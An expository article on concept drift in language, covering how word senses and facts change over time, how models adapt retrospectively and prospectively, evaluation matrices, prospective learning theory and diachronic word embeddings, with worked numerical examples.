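# Concept drift in language models and how they adapt to past and future linguistic change

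## Concept drift in language and two directions of adaptation

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and their correct outputs. In machine learning, the term covers any source of data that keeps changing after training, such as shopping records or temperature readings. Language is one such source because people coin words, stop using others and give old words new senses. A language model (a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next) continues to reflect the usage in its training text until somebody updates it.

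*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022), a study of comment moderation at a German newspaper, mentions "sick" and "wicked" as words that once had a negative meaning and can now have a positive one. Suppose a developer trains a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive or negative, on reviews from years in which nearly every "sick" meant ill or disgusting, so the word gets a strong negative weight. Ten years later, a customer writes "that drum solo was sick" as praise. The classifier, which has not been updated and has few other clues in the sentence, labels the review negative.

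Once the new sense has spread, the developer could collect recent reviews and retrain the classifier. Alternatively, the developer could have built the classifier from the start so that such a shift in meaning would harm its performance less. Distinguishing these two responses and scoring them separately requires some terminology.

### What drifts

Let $x$ be a text and $y$ its correct label, and let the joint distribution $p_t(x, y)$ give the probability of meeting that text with that label at time $t$. Garcia, Abilio and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings*, a review of methods for continuous flows of text, adopt the usual definition. Drift has occurred between times $t_0$ and $t_1$ if, for some $x$,

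$$p_{t_0}(x, y) \neq p_{t_1}(x, y).$$

Any difference, even a harmless one, satisfies this condition. The condition is more useful when the joint distribution is split into two factors, $p_t(x, y) = p_t(x)\,p_t(y \mid x)$, where $p_t(x)$ is how often the text $x$ occurs and $p_t(y \mid x)$ is how likely the label $y$ is given that text.

In virtual drift, also called covariate shift or data drift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes but the correct label for any given text does not. This happens when people write about different topics or use different words. In early 2020, for example, "quarantine" and "social distancing" abruptly went from rare to common in news coverage. The name "virtual" is slightly misleading, because a classifier can still fail badly when it has seen too few examples of the new text to have learned how to label it.

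Real drift is a change in the labelling relation, $p(y \mid x)$, so that the same text now deserves a different label. "Sick" is one example and "awful" is an older one. Garcia and colleagues reproduce an analysis in which the neighbours of "awful" were words like "majestic" and "solemn" in 1850s English, and "terrible" and "horrible" by the 1900s. Real drift can also occur without any change in the language. Justen and colleagues point out that if a newspaper's managers raise the threshold for blocking comments, a comment that moderators would have rejected last month becomes publishable.

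Label frequencies, $p(y)$, can move as well. In the German newspaper's data moderators rejected about 6.5% of comments, and a bitter election might double that share. Justen and colleagues file such changes under virtual drift, whereas Garcia and colleagues list them separately as label shift. The separate entry seems the better choice, because a change in label frequencies can reach into the labelling relation. Suppose a word appears in 1% of rejected comments and 0.1% of accepted ones. If moderators reject 6.5% of all comments, a comment with the word belongs to the rejected class with probability

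$$\frac{0.065 \times 0.01}{0.065 \times 0.01 + 0.935 \times 0.001} \approx 41\%,$$

and a classifier that knows only the word should let the comment through. Now double the share of rejected comments to 13% and leave the word's frequency within each class alone. The probability rises to 60%. The right decision flips although nobody uses the word differently.

Whether a new word sense changes $p(y \mid x)$ or $p(x)$ also depends on how much context $x$ includes. If $x$ is the single word "sick", the new sense changes $p(y \mid x)$. If $x$ is the whole sentence, the new sense changes $p(x)$, because sentences like "that drum solo was sick" hardly occurred before, while "she stayed home sick" keeps its old label. Models that read whole passages should be less affected by new senses than keyword lists, provided that the passage makes the sense clear, which it often does not. Franzese, Benamara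 and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, a lexicon of everyday words that have turned into insults, note that people who use such words often exploit the ambiguity so that they can deny the insult.

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Garcia and colleagues distinguish abrupt drift, which happens between one period and the next, from incremental drift, which takes several periods. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate until the new one stays, and in recurring drift, the old pattern returns. Pandemic vocabulary was an abrupt drift. A new slang sense probably fits the gradual pattern better, since its users live alongside people who have never heard it. Yearly updates can keep up with incremental drift but will lag months behind abrupt drift, and developers who discard old data will need it again if the drift recurs.

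In a language model, the input $x$ is the text so far, and the output $y$ is the next token (a word or part of one) rather than a separate label. So $p(y \mid x)$ depends on anything that could alter the next word, such as a new sense of a word, a new spelling or a new prime minister.

### Linguistic change and factual change

Linguistic change is change in the words, senses, spellings and constructions people use, while factual change is change in what those words report. When a company appoints a new chief executive, the correct answer to "Who runs the company?" changes, but the meaning of the question does not. When people start using "sick" as praise, the word gains a new sense, but the facts about what it describes stay the same. A model can be up to date on one kind of change and out of date on the other. The remedies also differ, since an up-to-date list of office-holders does not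 help a model interpret new slang.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *KoNeoBench*, a test based on 1,785 Korean neologisms (new words, or existing words with new senses). They insist that recent language change goes beyond factual updates. Most studies of ageing models nevertheless mix linguistic and factual change, mostly for practical reasons.

One reason is that the easiest way to study the effect of time is to sort text by date, but text from different dates differs in many ways at once. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, consider it nearly impossible to separate change over time from change of subject, because even a single source covers different subjects in different years. The medium can change too. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names, so a test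 on 2018 tweets partly measures the effect of the new limit. Agarwal and Nenkova's partial remedy is to use only tasks in which the correct label does not depend on the date, such as marking names in tweets or judging whether a product review is favourable. This excludes questions whose answers change over time, but the input still contains facts, and a model may well recognise a name more easily if its training text discussed the person.

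The other reason lies in language itself. New words often name new things. "Long covid", for example, entered English because of the illness. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) divides changes of meaning into "linguistic drifts", which are slow and regular changes in a word's core meaning, and "cultural shifts", which are changes in its associations. In *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) tried to tell the two apart by computer. They represented each word in each decade by a vector, a list of numbers that summarises which other words occur near it, and measured change in two ways. The first measure, how far a word's own vector had moved, was more sensitive to changes in "actually", "must" and "promise", which follow known regularities (from "I promise to pay you" to "the day promised to be lovely"). The second, how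 much a word's similarity to its nearest neighbours had changed, was more sensitive to changes in "gay", "virus" and "cell", which came from a community or a technology.

The researchers picked those six words as illustrations because linguists already knew their histories. The paper's larger test compared nouns with verbs across English, French and German. The researchers assumed that culture mostly changes nouns and regular drift mostly changes verbs, so the test supports the division only indirectly. The boundary also stays blurred even when the measurement works, as "cell" shows. The phone sense is a linguistic change because the word now means something else, but a change in the world caused it, and the texts that contain the new sense also contain new facts about phones.

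Cleaner comparisons try to isolate either changes in language or changes in facts. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) pairs sentences that contain a neologism with near-identical ones that use an ordinary word in its place, so the topic and surrounding facts stay the same. The ordinary words are not exact synonyms, but a difference in a model's output then comes mostly from the new word. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that developers update monthly, scores only the proper nouns on Wikipedia to isolate facts from everything else that changes on a page.

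### Retrospective and prospective adaptation

Retrospective adaptation means changing a system after drift has occurred, using evidence of that drift. The system must learn new usage, as when a developer retrains it on recent reviews in which "sick" is praise. It must also retain older usage, which is easy to neglect. Patients still write that they feel sick, and a historian's archive may contain only that sense of the word.

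Franzese and colleagues call the same pattern polysemy retention. "Snowflake" and "ratchet", for example, became insults but still mean an ice crystal and a tool. Drawing on earlier work, they warn that current models tend to treat words that are offensive only today as if they had always been offensive, because developers train them mainly on recent web text and tune them to modern moderation policies. For this reason, the team hid the word itself when they asked a model whether a list of dictionary definitions contained both an offensive and an inoffensive sense. Training models on newer text to teach them new senses can make this bias worse, because the old senses are rarer in that text.

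Prospective adaptation means making choices with data up to a given date to lower error on language used after that date. Slang for approval is known to change quickly, so even a developer who cannot foresee that "sick" will change meaning could reasonably choose a design that relies on whole sentences instead of single adjectives. Or the developer might train two candidate designs on text up to 2020, compare them on text from 2021, and then retrain the better one on all the text. Some of these choices depend on a forecast of the specific change, while others require only the expectation that something will change.

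These are working definitions, because the literature uses the words differently. *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) calls any learner fitted to past data retrospective and reserves "prospective" for learners that predict how the data will evolve. A second paper titled *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal theory of prospective learning in this sense.

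Retrospective and prospective adaptation differ in the date of the evidence they use, but they can share the same technique. Retraining a model in January 2025 on text from 2024 is retrospective with respect to 2024. The same training run is also partly prospective if the developer chose the training recipe because it had continued to work well on later text in earlier trials.

Supplying a model with information at the time of use involves both directions of adaptation. A user may put the definition of a new word in the prompt, or a search system may retrieve a page that explains it. This step is retrospective because the information arrives after the change, and it requires no retraining. But the model must apply an unfamiliar definition to an unfamiliar sentence, a skill it can only have learned before its data cutoff (the date after which no text entered its training data). Training that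 skill is therefore prospective. Lee and colleagues test a related contrast by asking each model to define a neologism first from the word alone and then with a usage example.

Having a word's meaning may not be enough for a model to use it well. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 100 new words, with three checks of whether it knew each one. It passed all three for 64 of the words but produced a good Chinese translation for only 53% of the sentences containing them. A fairer baseline than 100% is the 67 to 73% that GPT-4 and other leading systems of the time achieved across the full set of sentences when an ordinary word replaced the neologism. Against that baseline, the gap between knowing a word and using it is about 14 to 20 points, though the sample is small and the model is old.

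### Perplexity and the evaluation matrix

The most common measure of how well a language model fits text from a given period is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

To calculate perplexity, we average the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, reverse the sign and exponentiate. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every actual token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If one token in ten is instead a new word to which the model gives a probability of one in a thousand, perplexity rises to about 6.9.

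Perplexity needs no labels, so researchers can compute it on any dated text. But it is computed over every token, so new names and page layouts affect it as well as new word senses. Agarwal and Nenkova caution that perplexity is also sensitive to document length, and they cite an earlier study by Röttger and Pierrehumbert, which found that perplexity can change a lot while performance on a classification task changes little. A rise in perplexity on later text is evidence that the text has changed, but weak evidence of how many more mistakes a user will see.

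Measuring adaptation with any score, such as perplexity or error rate, requires testing several models on several time periods. An evaluation matrix arranges these scores with one row per data cutoff and one column per test period. TiC-LM uses such a matrix with monthly steps. The invented numbers below are error rates in percent for three models with data cutoffs at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

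| Data cutoff | Test text from 2023 | Test text from 2024 | Test text from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 2024 | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| 2025 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

The diagonal cells, where the test text comes from the last year of training data, show how well each model caught up. They average (10 + 11 + 10)/3 = 10.3. The cells below the diagonal, where the test text is older than that year, measure backward performance, or how well the models retained older usage. They average (12 + 15 + 12)/3 = 13.0. The cells above the diagonal, where the test text is newer than anything in training, measure forward performance, which a successful prospective choice would improve. They average (14 + 20 + 15)/3 = 16.3.

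Agarwal and Nenkova distinguish two effects, which appear here in the rows and the columns. Along the 2023 row, error rises from 10 to 20 as one fixed model is tested on later text, which they call temporal deterioration. Down the 2025 column, error falls from 20 to 10 as the training data becomes more recent, which is the gain from retraining. A study with a single test year has only a column, so it can show that newer training data helps but not that any model got worse.

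Averaging all nine cells gives 13.2. Swapping the rows and columns produces a table with 10, 12, 15 in its first row, 14, 11, 12 in its second, and 20, 15, 10 in its third. The pooled score is still 13.2, but backward error is now 16.3 and forward error is 13.0, the reverse of the original. The original system is therefore better on older text, which suits an archive, and the swapped one is better on newer text, which suits a social network. The pooled score doesn't show this difference.

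Pooling results across test years also misleads within a single system. Updating the 2024 model to the 2025 version cut error on 2025 text from 15 to 10 but raised it on 2023 text from 12 to 15. The average error over the three test years fell only from 12.7 to 12.3, which hides both changes.

Even when the three averages are reported separately, readers need to know how each was computed. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which tests image recognition over time, averages the cells below the diagonal without adjustment and calls the result backward transfer. It notes that earlier work first subtracted the diagonal cell in the same column. For the table above, subtracting first gives (2 + 5 + 1)/3, or 2.7 points of added error, while the plain average is 13.0. The averages also depend on distance in time. The forward average of 16.3 combines text one year past the cutoff (14 and 15) with text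 two years past it (20), and a matrix covering more years would include even more distant text.

Text from some periods is also harder to model than text from others. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting, in each column, the score of a reference model trained on data from all the months, which leaves the loss due to the cutoff and the updating method. Without such a correction, a year of unusual news can be mistaken for a year of rapid drift.

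A model can have low forward error without prospective adaptation, either because the test topics were stable or because the model is larger and better overall. Crediting a particular choice requires comparing the cells above the diagonal for two systems that have the same data cutoff and differ only in that choice.

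## What theory says about learning for a changing future

Most guarantees in machine learning assume that training examples and future examples come independently from one fixed distribution. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard framework of this kind, a learner with enough examples will very probably find a predictor nearly as good as the best one available to it. This guarantee no longer applies once the distribution drifts. De Silva and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a process that unfolds over time. In their theory, a learner can do well when the change follows a pattern, provided it takes the date into account.

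### A predictor for every future step

The data form a stochastic process, a sequence of random pairs $Z_t = (X_t, Y_t)$, where $X_t$ is an input and $Y_t$ is its label. The distribution may differ at every step, and each pair may depend on earlier ones. A prospective learner receives the pairs up to step $t$ and returns an infinite sequence of predictors, $h = (h_1, h_2, \dots)$, where $h_s$ predicts labels for inputs that arrive at step $s$. A single program that takes the date as a second input can represent the whole sequence. Such a program could label "sick" as criticism in a review from one year and as praise in a review from another.

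The learner gets no more training after step $t$. Its score is its average loss from then on:

$$L_t(h) = \limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{\ell_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) + \dots + \ell_{t+n}(h_{t+n})}{n}.$$

Here $\ell_s(h_s)$ is the loss of the predictor $h_s$ on the pair at step $s$, for example 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the limit superior covers cases where the average does not converge. The prospective risk $R_t(h)$ is the expected value of this score given the data seen so far. The prospective Bayes risk $R_t^*$ is the lowest risk that any learner with the same data could achieve. In the evaluation matrix, prospective risk corresponds to the cells to the right of the data cutoff in a single row that continues forever, so performance on older text counts only if the older usage comes back.

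The obvious alternative is to fit one predictor to all past data:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\ell_1(h) + \dots + \ell_t(h)}{t},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of predictors the learner may choose from. De Silva and colleagues call this time-agnostic empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A developer who pools ten years of reviews and ignores their dates is doing roughly this.

### An alternating label and a two-state chain

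Suppose there is no informative input, and the label is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. A rule that always predicts 0 is wrong on 20% of odd steps and 80% of even steps, which is half the time overall. A rule that always predicts 1 is also wrong half the time, and more data does not improve either rule. A rule that predicts 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps is wrong 20% of the time, which is the best possible because the remaining error is due to chance.

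The learner does not need to be given the full pattern beforehand. De Silva and colleagues also tried one learner that was not given the relationship between the odd and even probabilities, and another that had to use a statistical test to determine whether the distribution had changed. Both approached 20%, but they needed more samples.

In the other example, the label follows a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain has two states and stays where it is with probability 0.1, so it usually flips. If the state is 0 now, the best prediction for the next step is 1, with an error of 10%. Two steps ahead, the chain is back at 0 if it flipped twice or stayed twice, which has probability $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, so the best error is 18%. In general, the best error $k$ steps ahead is

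$$e_k = \frac{1 - 0.8^k}{2}.$$

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible error | 10% | 18% | 33.6% | 44.6% | 49.4% |

Foresight fades with distance. Averaged over an infinite future, the best error is 50%, so even a perfect model of the chain scores no better than a coin. De Silva and colleagues therefore also consider a discounted risk, in which each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the step before. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best discounted risk is

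$$0.1 \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.9^{k-1}\, \frac{1 - 0.8^k}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{2(1 - 0.72)} \approx 0.357.$$

The discount is a practical choice. A developer who retrains every month cares mostly about the next few weeks and would discount steeply, while one who ships a model in a device that never gets updates would discount very little.

Forecasts of the distant future can still beat a coin flip, because the long-run frequencies of the states remain useful even after information about the current state is lost. If a chain stays in state 0 with probability 0.9 and in state 1 with probability 0.5, it spends five sixths of its time in state 0. Always predicting 0 is therefore wrong one time in six, however far ahead the prediction reaches.

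### What the theorems guarantee

De Silva and colleagues define two standards of success. Given enough past data, a strong prospective learner gets arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk with arbitrarily high probability. A weak prospective learner need only beat chance by some fixed margin. In Proposition 1, they state that time-agnostic ERM fails even the weak standard on some processes, and meets the weak standard but not the strong one on others.

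The proof constructs an example of each. If the label of every input flips at every step, any fixed rule is wrong half the time. The milder case has three equally common inputs, $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and only the label of $0$ flips at every step, while the other two never change. The best fixed rule is always right on $-1$ and $1$ and wrong half the time on $0$, for an error of $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$. A rule that uses the date makes no errors. The paper gives the fixed rule's error as 1/3 because it adds the errors at odd and even steps instead of averaging them, but the conclusion holds either way.

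Language probably resembles the milder case, because most words keep their meanings from one year to the next. A model that ignores dates can therefore score well on average but still fail regularly on the few words whose meanings have changed.

Theorem 1 is the positive result. It concerns prospective ERM, which searches over sequences of predictors instead of single predictors and picks the one with the lowest loss on past data. (Strictly, it compares the worst running average of each sequence over the later part of the record.) The theorem says that prospective ERM is a strong learner under these conditions:

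- The process belongs to a finite family of possible processes.
- The set of sequences that the learner may choose from grows over time, and the best sequence in it approaches the Bayes risk.
- The past loss of every sequence in the set approaches its long-run future loss, with a gap that shrinks to zero for all of them at once. This is uniform concentration.

Uniform concentration is the condition that is hard to meet for language, because it requires that each candidate's past performance can be used to predict its later performance. In the drum-solo example, a rule that treats "sick" as criticism is almost always right on the older reviews, and those reviews give no evidence that it will fail ten years later.

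A second theorem shows that the learner can satisfy these conditions for a finite family of processes whenever some countable set of sequences comes arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk. In the simplest case, a periodic process whose pattern repeats every $T$ steps, prospective ERM amounts to training $T$ separate predictors, one for each position in the cycle, and the data it needs grows at most in proportion to $T$. A yearly cycle in weekly text would need 52 predictors, each with one week of new text per year. Theorem 1 does not specify how much data is enough.

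The guarantee is also relative to the Bayes risk, which may be high. For the chain that usually flips, the Bayes risk without discounting is 50%, which random guessing already achieves.

### Experiments with digits, photographs and trends

De Silva and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). In the synthetic test, the correct label was the sign of a number for 20 steps, the opposite sign for the next 20, and so on. The image tests cycled through four tasks, switching every ten steps. The labels' meanings changed between tasks, so label 1 stood for class 1, then class 4, then class 6.

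The prospective learner was an ordinary neural network that also took the date as input, encoded as 50 numbers from sine and cosine waves. The researchers compared it with a network fitted to all past data and with two methods that update a network continually as data arrives. Chance error was 50% on the synthetic task and 74.2% on the image tasks. The prospective network approached the Bayes risk on all three datasets, while the others stayed far above it.

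The scoring favours the prospective network, because each continually updated network had to stop learning at step $t$ and use its latest predictor forever, whereas in practice it would go on learning. But in the step-by-step results on the synthetic task, the error of many of these networks spiked whenever the task switched, even though they kept updating. The Future Learning Collective distinguish adapting to a new task from anticipating it. A learner that only adapts can master both tasks and still be wrong for a while after every switch. They recommend that a learner both adapt and anticipate.

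The results depended a good deal on how the date was encoded and where it was attached. The encoding used waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps, and the tasks in these tests recurred every 40 steps, so one pair of waves matched the cycle exactly. The networks did poorly on MNIST when the researchers instead used the much slower waves that mark word positions in the original Transformer, the network design behind most language models. Attaching the date to the input image instead of to a later layer raised the error on CIFAR-10 by almost 0.2.

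Further tests made the order of the tasks partly random. A Markov chain determined which of two tasks came next for ten steps, then another chain did the same with two different tasks for the next ten. The prospective network again approached the Bayes risk. But in an appendix, the researchers removed this schedule and used a single unchanging chain with two tasks throughout. The prospective network then did no better than the time-agnostic one, even when the near future was weighted more heavily. It seems that the network had relied on the fixed schedule, and that the date is of little use without one.

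*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, relaxes some of these restrictions. It uses a process in which the inputs and the boundary between the two labels move steadily upwards, so every step brings a task that has never occurred before. A network that encoded the date as powers ($t$, $t^2$, $t^3$ and so on) learned the trend and did best on future data, while the network with wave encodings did worse. On a periodic process, the network with wave encodings did better than the one with powers. The encoding therefore has to suit the kind of change, so choosing one requires some idea of what change to expect.

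The same paper reports that the method still works when samples arrive irregularly, with none at some steps and several at others. A network that could reuse stored data needed about 250 samples, while one trained on each sample only once needed nearly ten times as many. Decision trees with the date as an input also approached the Bayes risk, and did so faster than the neural network.

De Silva and colleagues also tested whether language models could continue such sequences. They gave Llama-7B (from Meta) and Gemma-7B (from Google) a description of the process and between 1 and 100 past outcomes, written as zeros and ones, and asked for the 20 most likely next outcomes. Neither model improved as the prompt grew longer, even when the outcomes were independent draws from a fixed distribution. Both also failed a simpler control, in which they had to produce a 1 with probability 0.75. The researchers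 say that these tests are not conclusive. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were small and date from 2023 and 2024, and performance on strings of digits is weak evidence of how a model copes with new usage.

### When predictions change the data

In all these experiments, the learner's predictions don't affect future data, but a deployed system's predictions often do. For example, spammers change their messages to get past a spam filter once it is in use, as Bai, Acharyya and colleagues point out in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (2025).

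De Silva and colleagues include a formal scenario in which the learner's predictions affect future labels. The label stays the same at the next step with probability $\theta_0$ if the learner predicts 0, and with probability $\theta_1$ if it predicts 1. If $\theta_0 = 0.9$ and $\theta_1 = 0.1$, predicting 0 tends to keep the label the same and predicting 1 tends to flip it. A learner that sees each label before predicting the next will therefore be right 90% of the time when the current label is 0 but only 10% of the time when it is 1, whichever label it predicts.

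The choice doesn't affect the expected error on the next step, but it greatly affects the error rate over many steps. A learner that always predicts that the current label will repeat keeps the process at 0 for 90% of the time and errs on 18% of steps. One that always predicts the opposite label keeps the process at 1 for 90% of the time and errs on 82% of steps. A learner that minimises only its next error could end up with either policy.

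The original paper does not really test the case where predictions affect future data. Its plotted example sets both probabilities to 0.1, so the predictions have no effect on the data and the best discounted risk is again 0.357. Bai, Acharyya and colleagues go further and prove that, under conditions similar to those of Theorem 1, a learner whose decisions affect its future data also approaches the best achievable risk. How quickly it does so is still unknown.

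Their test is a foraging task in which an agent moves along a track of seven cells. Food appears alternately at two of the cells and then dwindles, so the best strategy is to leave one patch before it runs out and reach the other just as the food arrives. Their learner found good strategies orders of magnitude faster than standard reinforcement learning methods, which learn from rewards by trial and error. However, the researchers assume that the agent's moves affect what it collects but not the food's timetable. Spammers, by contrast, react to the filter, and users respell words to avoid moderation systems. The task does not test this harder form of feedback.

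### From timetables to new words

None of these experiments uses dated text, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results carry over to it. Their tasks recur on a timetable or follow a smooth trend, while many new words come from events nobody could have foreseen. A learner with all the text written up to 2018 and a perfect encoding of the date would still have had no grounds to expect "long covid". Allowing for the term would not have lowered the loss of any sequence of predictors on past text.

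The image tests also involve much more repetition than the history of a word like "awful". Each 50,000-sample sequence used in the tests contains 1,250 complete cycles of the four tasks. The meaning of "awful" has changed from "majestic" to "terrible" only once, so a learner that followed only that word would have had nothing to extrapolate from until the change was under way.

Defenders of the framework can answer that it was never meant to foresee everything. The Future Learning Collective describe futures as only "partially learnable" and conjecture that some sequences of tasks are beyond any learner with finite data. Bai, Shuai and colleagues state that prospective learning is meaningful when tasks evolve predictably. The theory compares a learner with the Bayes risk, which unforeseeable events raise, so missing those events does not count against the learner. The trend experiment also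 shows that prospective learning does not require exact recurrence.

Another reply is that the pattern may appear across many words. A learner that has seen thousands of earlier coinages might estimate how quickly new slang spreads or which kinds of word tend to gain new senses, even if it cannot predict next year's slang. Each word would then count as one repetition, which would make up for how rarely any single word changes. Whether linguistic change is regular enough for this is an empirical question.

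Much drift also does not require a predictor to know the date. The Future Learning Collective notes that label probabilities can change dramatically while the best decision stays the same. For example, if moderators go from rejecting 60% of comments containing a certain word to rejecting 90%, a classifier that already rejects them needs no change. A time-agnostic predictor also loses less when it has more context, because a label based on a whole passage depends less on the date than one based on a single word.

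These replies defend the framework well, but the practical claim remains rather modest. The theory identifies conditions under which using the date must eventually help, though it gives no evidence that language meets them.

### How far back to look

Even if nobody can forecast the direction of change, a developer can choose how much past data to use. Han, Huang and Wang (2024) study this choice in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, where the task is to estimate how well a model performs now. Usually there are few recent examples and many old ones. The natural estimate is the model's average loss over a window of the last $k$ periods. A longer window reduces noise because it contains more examples, but it can add bias because the older examples may come from a different distribution than the current one.

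Suppose that the model's true average loss changes by at most $\Delta$ from one period to the next, and that each period supplies one example. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the estimation error is at most about

$$(k-1)\Delta + \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}}.$$

The bias term grows with the window and the noise term shrinks. With $\Delta = 0.001$, the bound comes to the following.

| Window $k$ | Bias | Noise | Total |
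|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.316 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.199 |
| 400 | 0.399 | 0.050 | 0.449 |

The best window length is of order $\Delta^{-2/3}$, and the resulting error is of order $\Delta^{1/3}$. If the drift rate $\Delta$ increases eightfold, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length, and the error doubles even with that window.

Developers rarely know $\Delta$, so Han and colleagues compare the estimate from each window with the estimates from all shorter ones. If two estimates differ by more than noise can explain, the method treats the excess as a sign of bias. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise. They prove that the result is nearly as accurate as if the best trade-off had been known in advance. To choose between two models, they apply the method to the difference between the models' losses. For a larger set, they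 run a knockout tournament.

One of their tests used the abstracts of 118,883 machine-learning papers from 2020 to 2023 to estimate, week by week, the share that contained "deep", "neural", "dnn" or "dnns". Each candidate model was an average over a different stretch of past weeks, and each method selected among these models. The average squared error, in thousandths, was 6.7 when the selection used only the latest week, 2.4 with the adaptive window, and 1.7 with a fixed window of 64 weeks. In a test on apartment prices in Dubai, where the shifts were more abrupt, a four-month window did best with an error of 0.069, compared with 0.071 for the adaptive method and 0.095 for using the entire past.

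The adaptive method did not perform best in either comparison, but it avoided the large errors that a badly chosen fixed window produced. The word counts changed slowly enough that old data stayed useful. But these counts reflect what researchers write about, and a word whose meaning is shifting could require a much shorter window.

A short window does not handle patterned change either. In the alternating example, a learner that considered only the latest step would repeat the last label. Two neighbouring labels differ with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, so even if the learner retrained after every step, it would be wrong 68% of the time, more often than if it ignored dates altogether. Han and colleagues list the use of trends and seasons as future work.

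Their guarantee also covers only the present period. If a model will be used $s$ periods from now, drift can add as much as $s\Delta$ to the bias under the same assumption. This extra term does not depend on the window length $k$, so the best window stays the same and changing it cannot remove the added error.

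## What text archives show about the pace and predictability of change

The best window of past data depends on how fast language changes, and learning from earlier coinages works only if the change follows a pattern. Researchers have studied the speed and regularity of change in archives of dated text, mostly by measuring how much word meanings change from one period to the next.

### One vector per word and decade

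In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) used six text archives in English, French, German and Chinese. The largest, from Google Books, has about 850 billion words of English. For each decade, they trained a vector for each word to predict the words within four places of it, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

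Vectors from two decades are not directly comparable, because training fixes only the angles between vectors, and the whole space can come out rotated. Let $W^{(t)}$ be the matrix with one column per word for decade $t$. The researchers looked for the rotation that brings one decade as close as possible to the next:

$$R^{(t)} = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \left\lVert Q W^{(t)} - W^{(t+1)} \right\rVert_F.$$

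This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The constraint $Q^\top Q = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve the angles between word vectors from the same decade. The norm is the square root of the summed squared differences. After alignment, the change in a word is the cosine distance between its two vectors, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

The nearest neighbours of "wanting", for example, included "lacking" and "deficient" in the 1900s, and "wanted" and "wishing" by the 1990s. The invented vectors below have two dimensions instead of the 300 the researchers used.

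| Word | 1900s | 1990s, as trained | 1990s, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| lacking | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| wishing | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| wanting | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) |

Without the rotation, "lacking" would seem to have moved a distance of 1, although its meaning has not changed. After the rotation, its distance is 0, and the distance for "wanting" is $1 - (0.96 \times 0.28 + 0.28 \times 0.96) \approx 0.46$. In a real vocabulary, thousands of stable words determine the rotation, so one word that has moved hardly affects it.

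On the large English archive, the procedure got the direction right for all 28 documented shifts that the researchers checked. It was less reliable when it searched freely for changes. Of the ten words it ranked as having changed most in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, the researchers judged that seven had really changed meaning. "Romance" made the list only because book covers sometimes carried advertisements.

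### One vector per occurrence

A single vector per decade blends all of a word's senses, so a new sense that is still rare barely moves it. Newer methods run each sentence through a language model and take a separate vector for every occurrence of the word. This gives $m$ vectors $a_1, \dots, a_m$ from the earlier archive and $n$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ from the later one. A standard measure of change is the average distance $\delta$ over all pairs:

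$$\frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta(a_i, b_j).$$

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, propose matching each occurrence with its closest counterpart in the other period instead:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{1 \le j \le n} \delta(a_i, b_j).$$

They compute this in both directions and take the average. Suppose "sick" always means ill in the earlier archive, but is praise in a tenth of its uses in the later one. Suppose also that two illness uses are 0.1 apart on average, that the closest match is 0.05 away, and that praise is 0.7 from any illness use. The all-pairs average rises from 0.10 to $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.16$. Matching later uses to earlier ones gives $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.115$, while matching earlier uses to later ones still gives 0.05. The difference between the two directions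 indicates that the word has gained a sense and kept the old one, so a model needs to know both.

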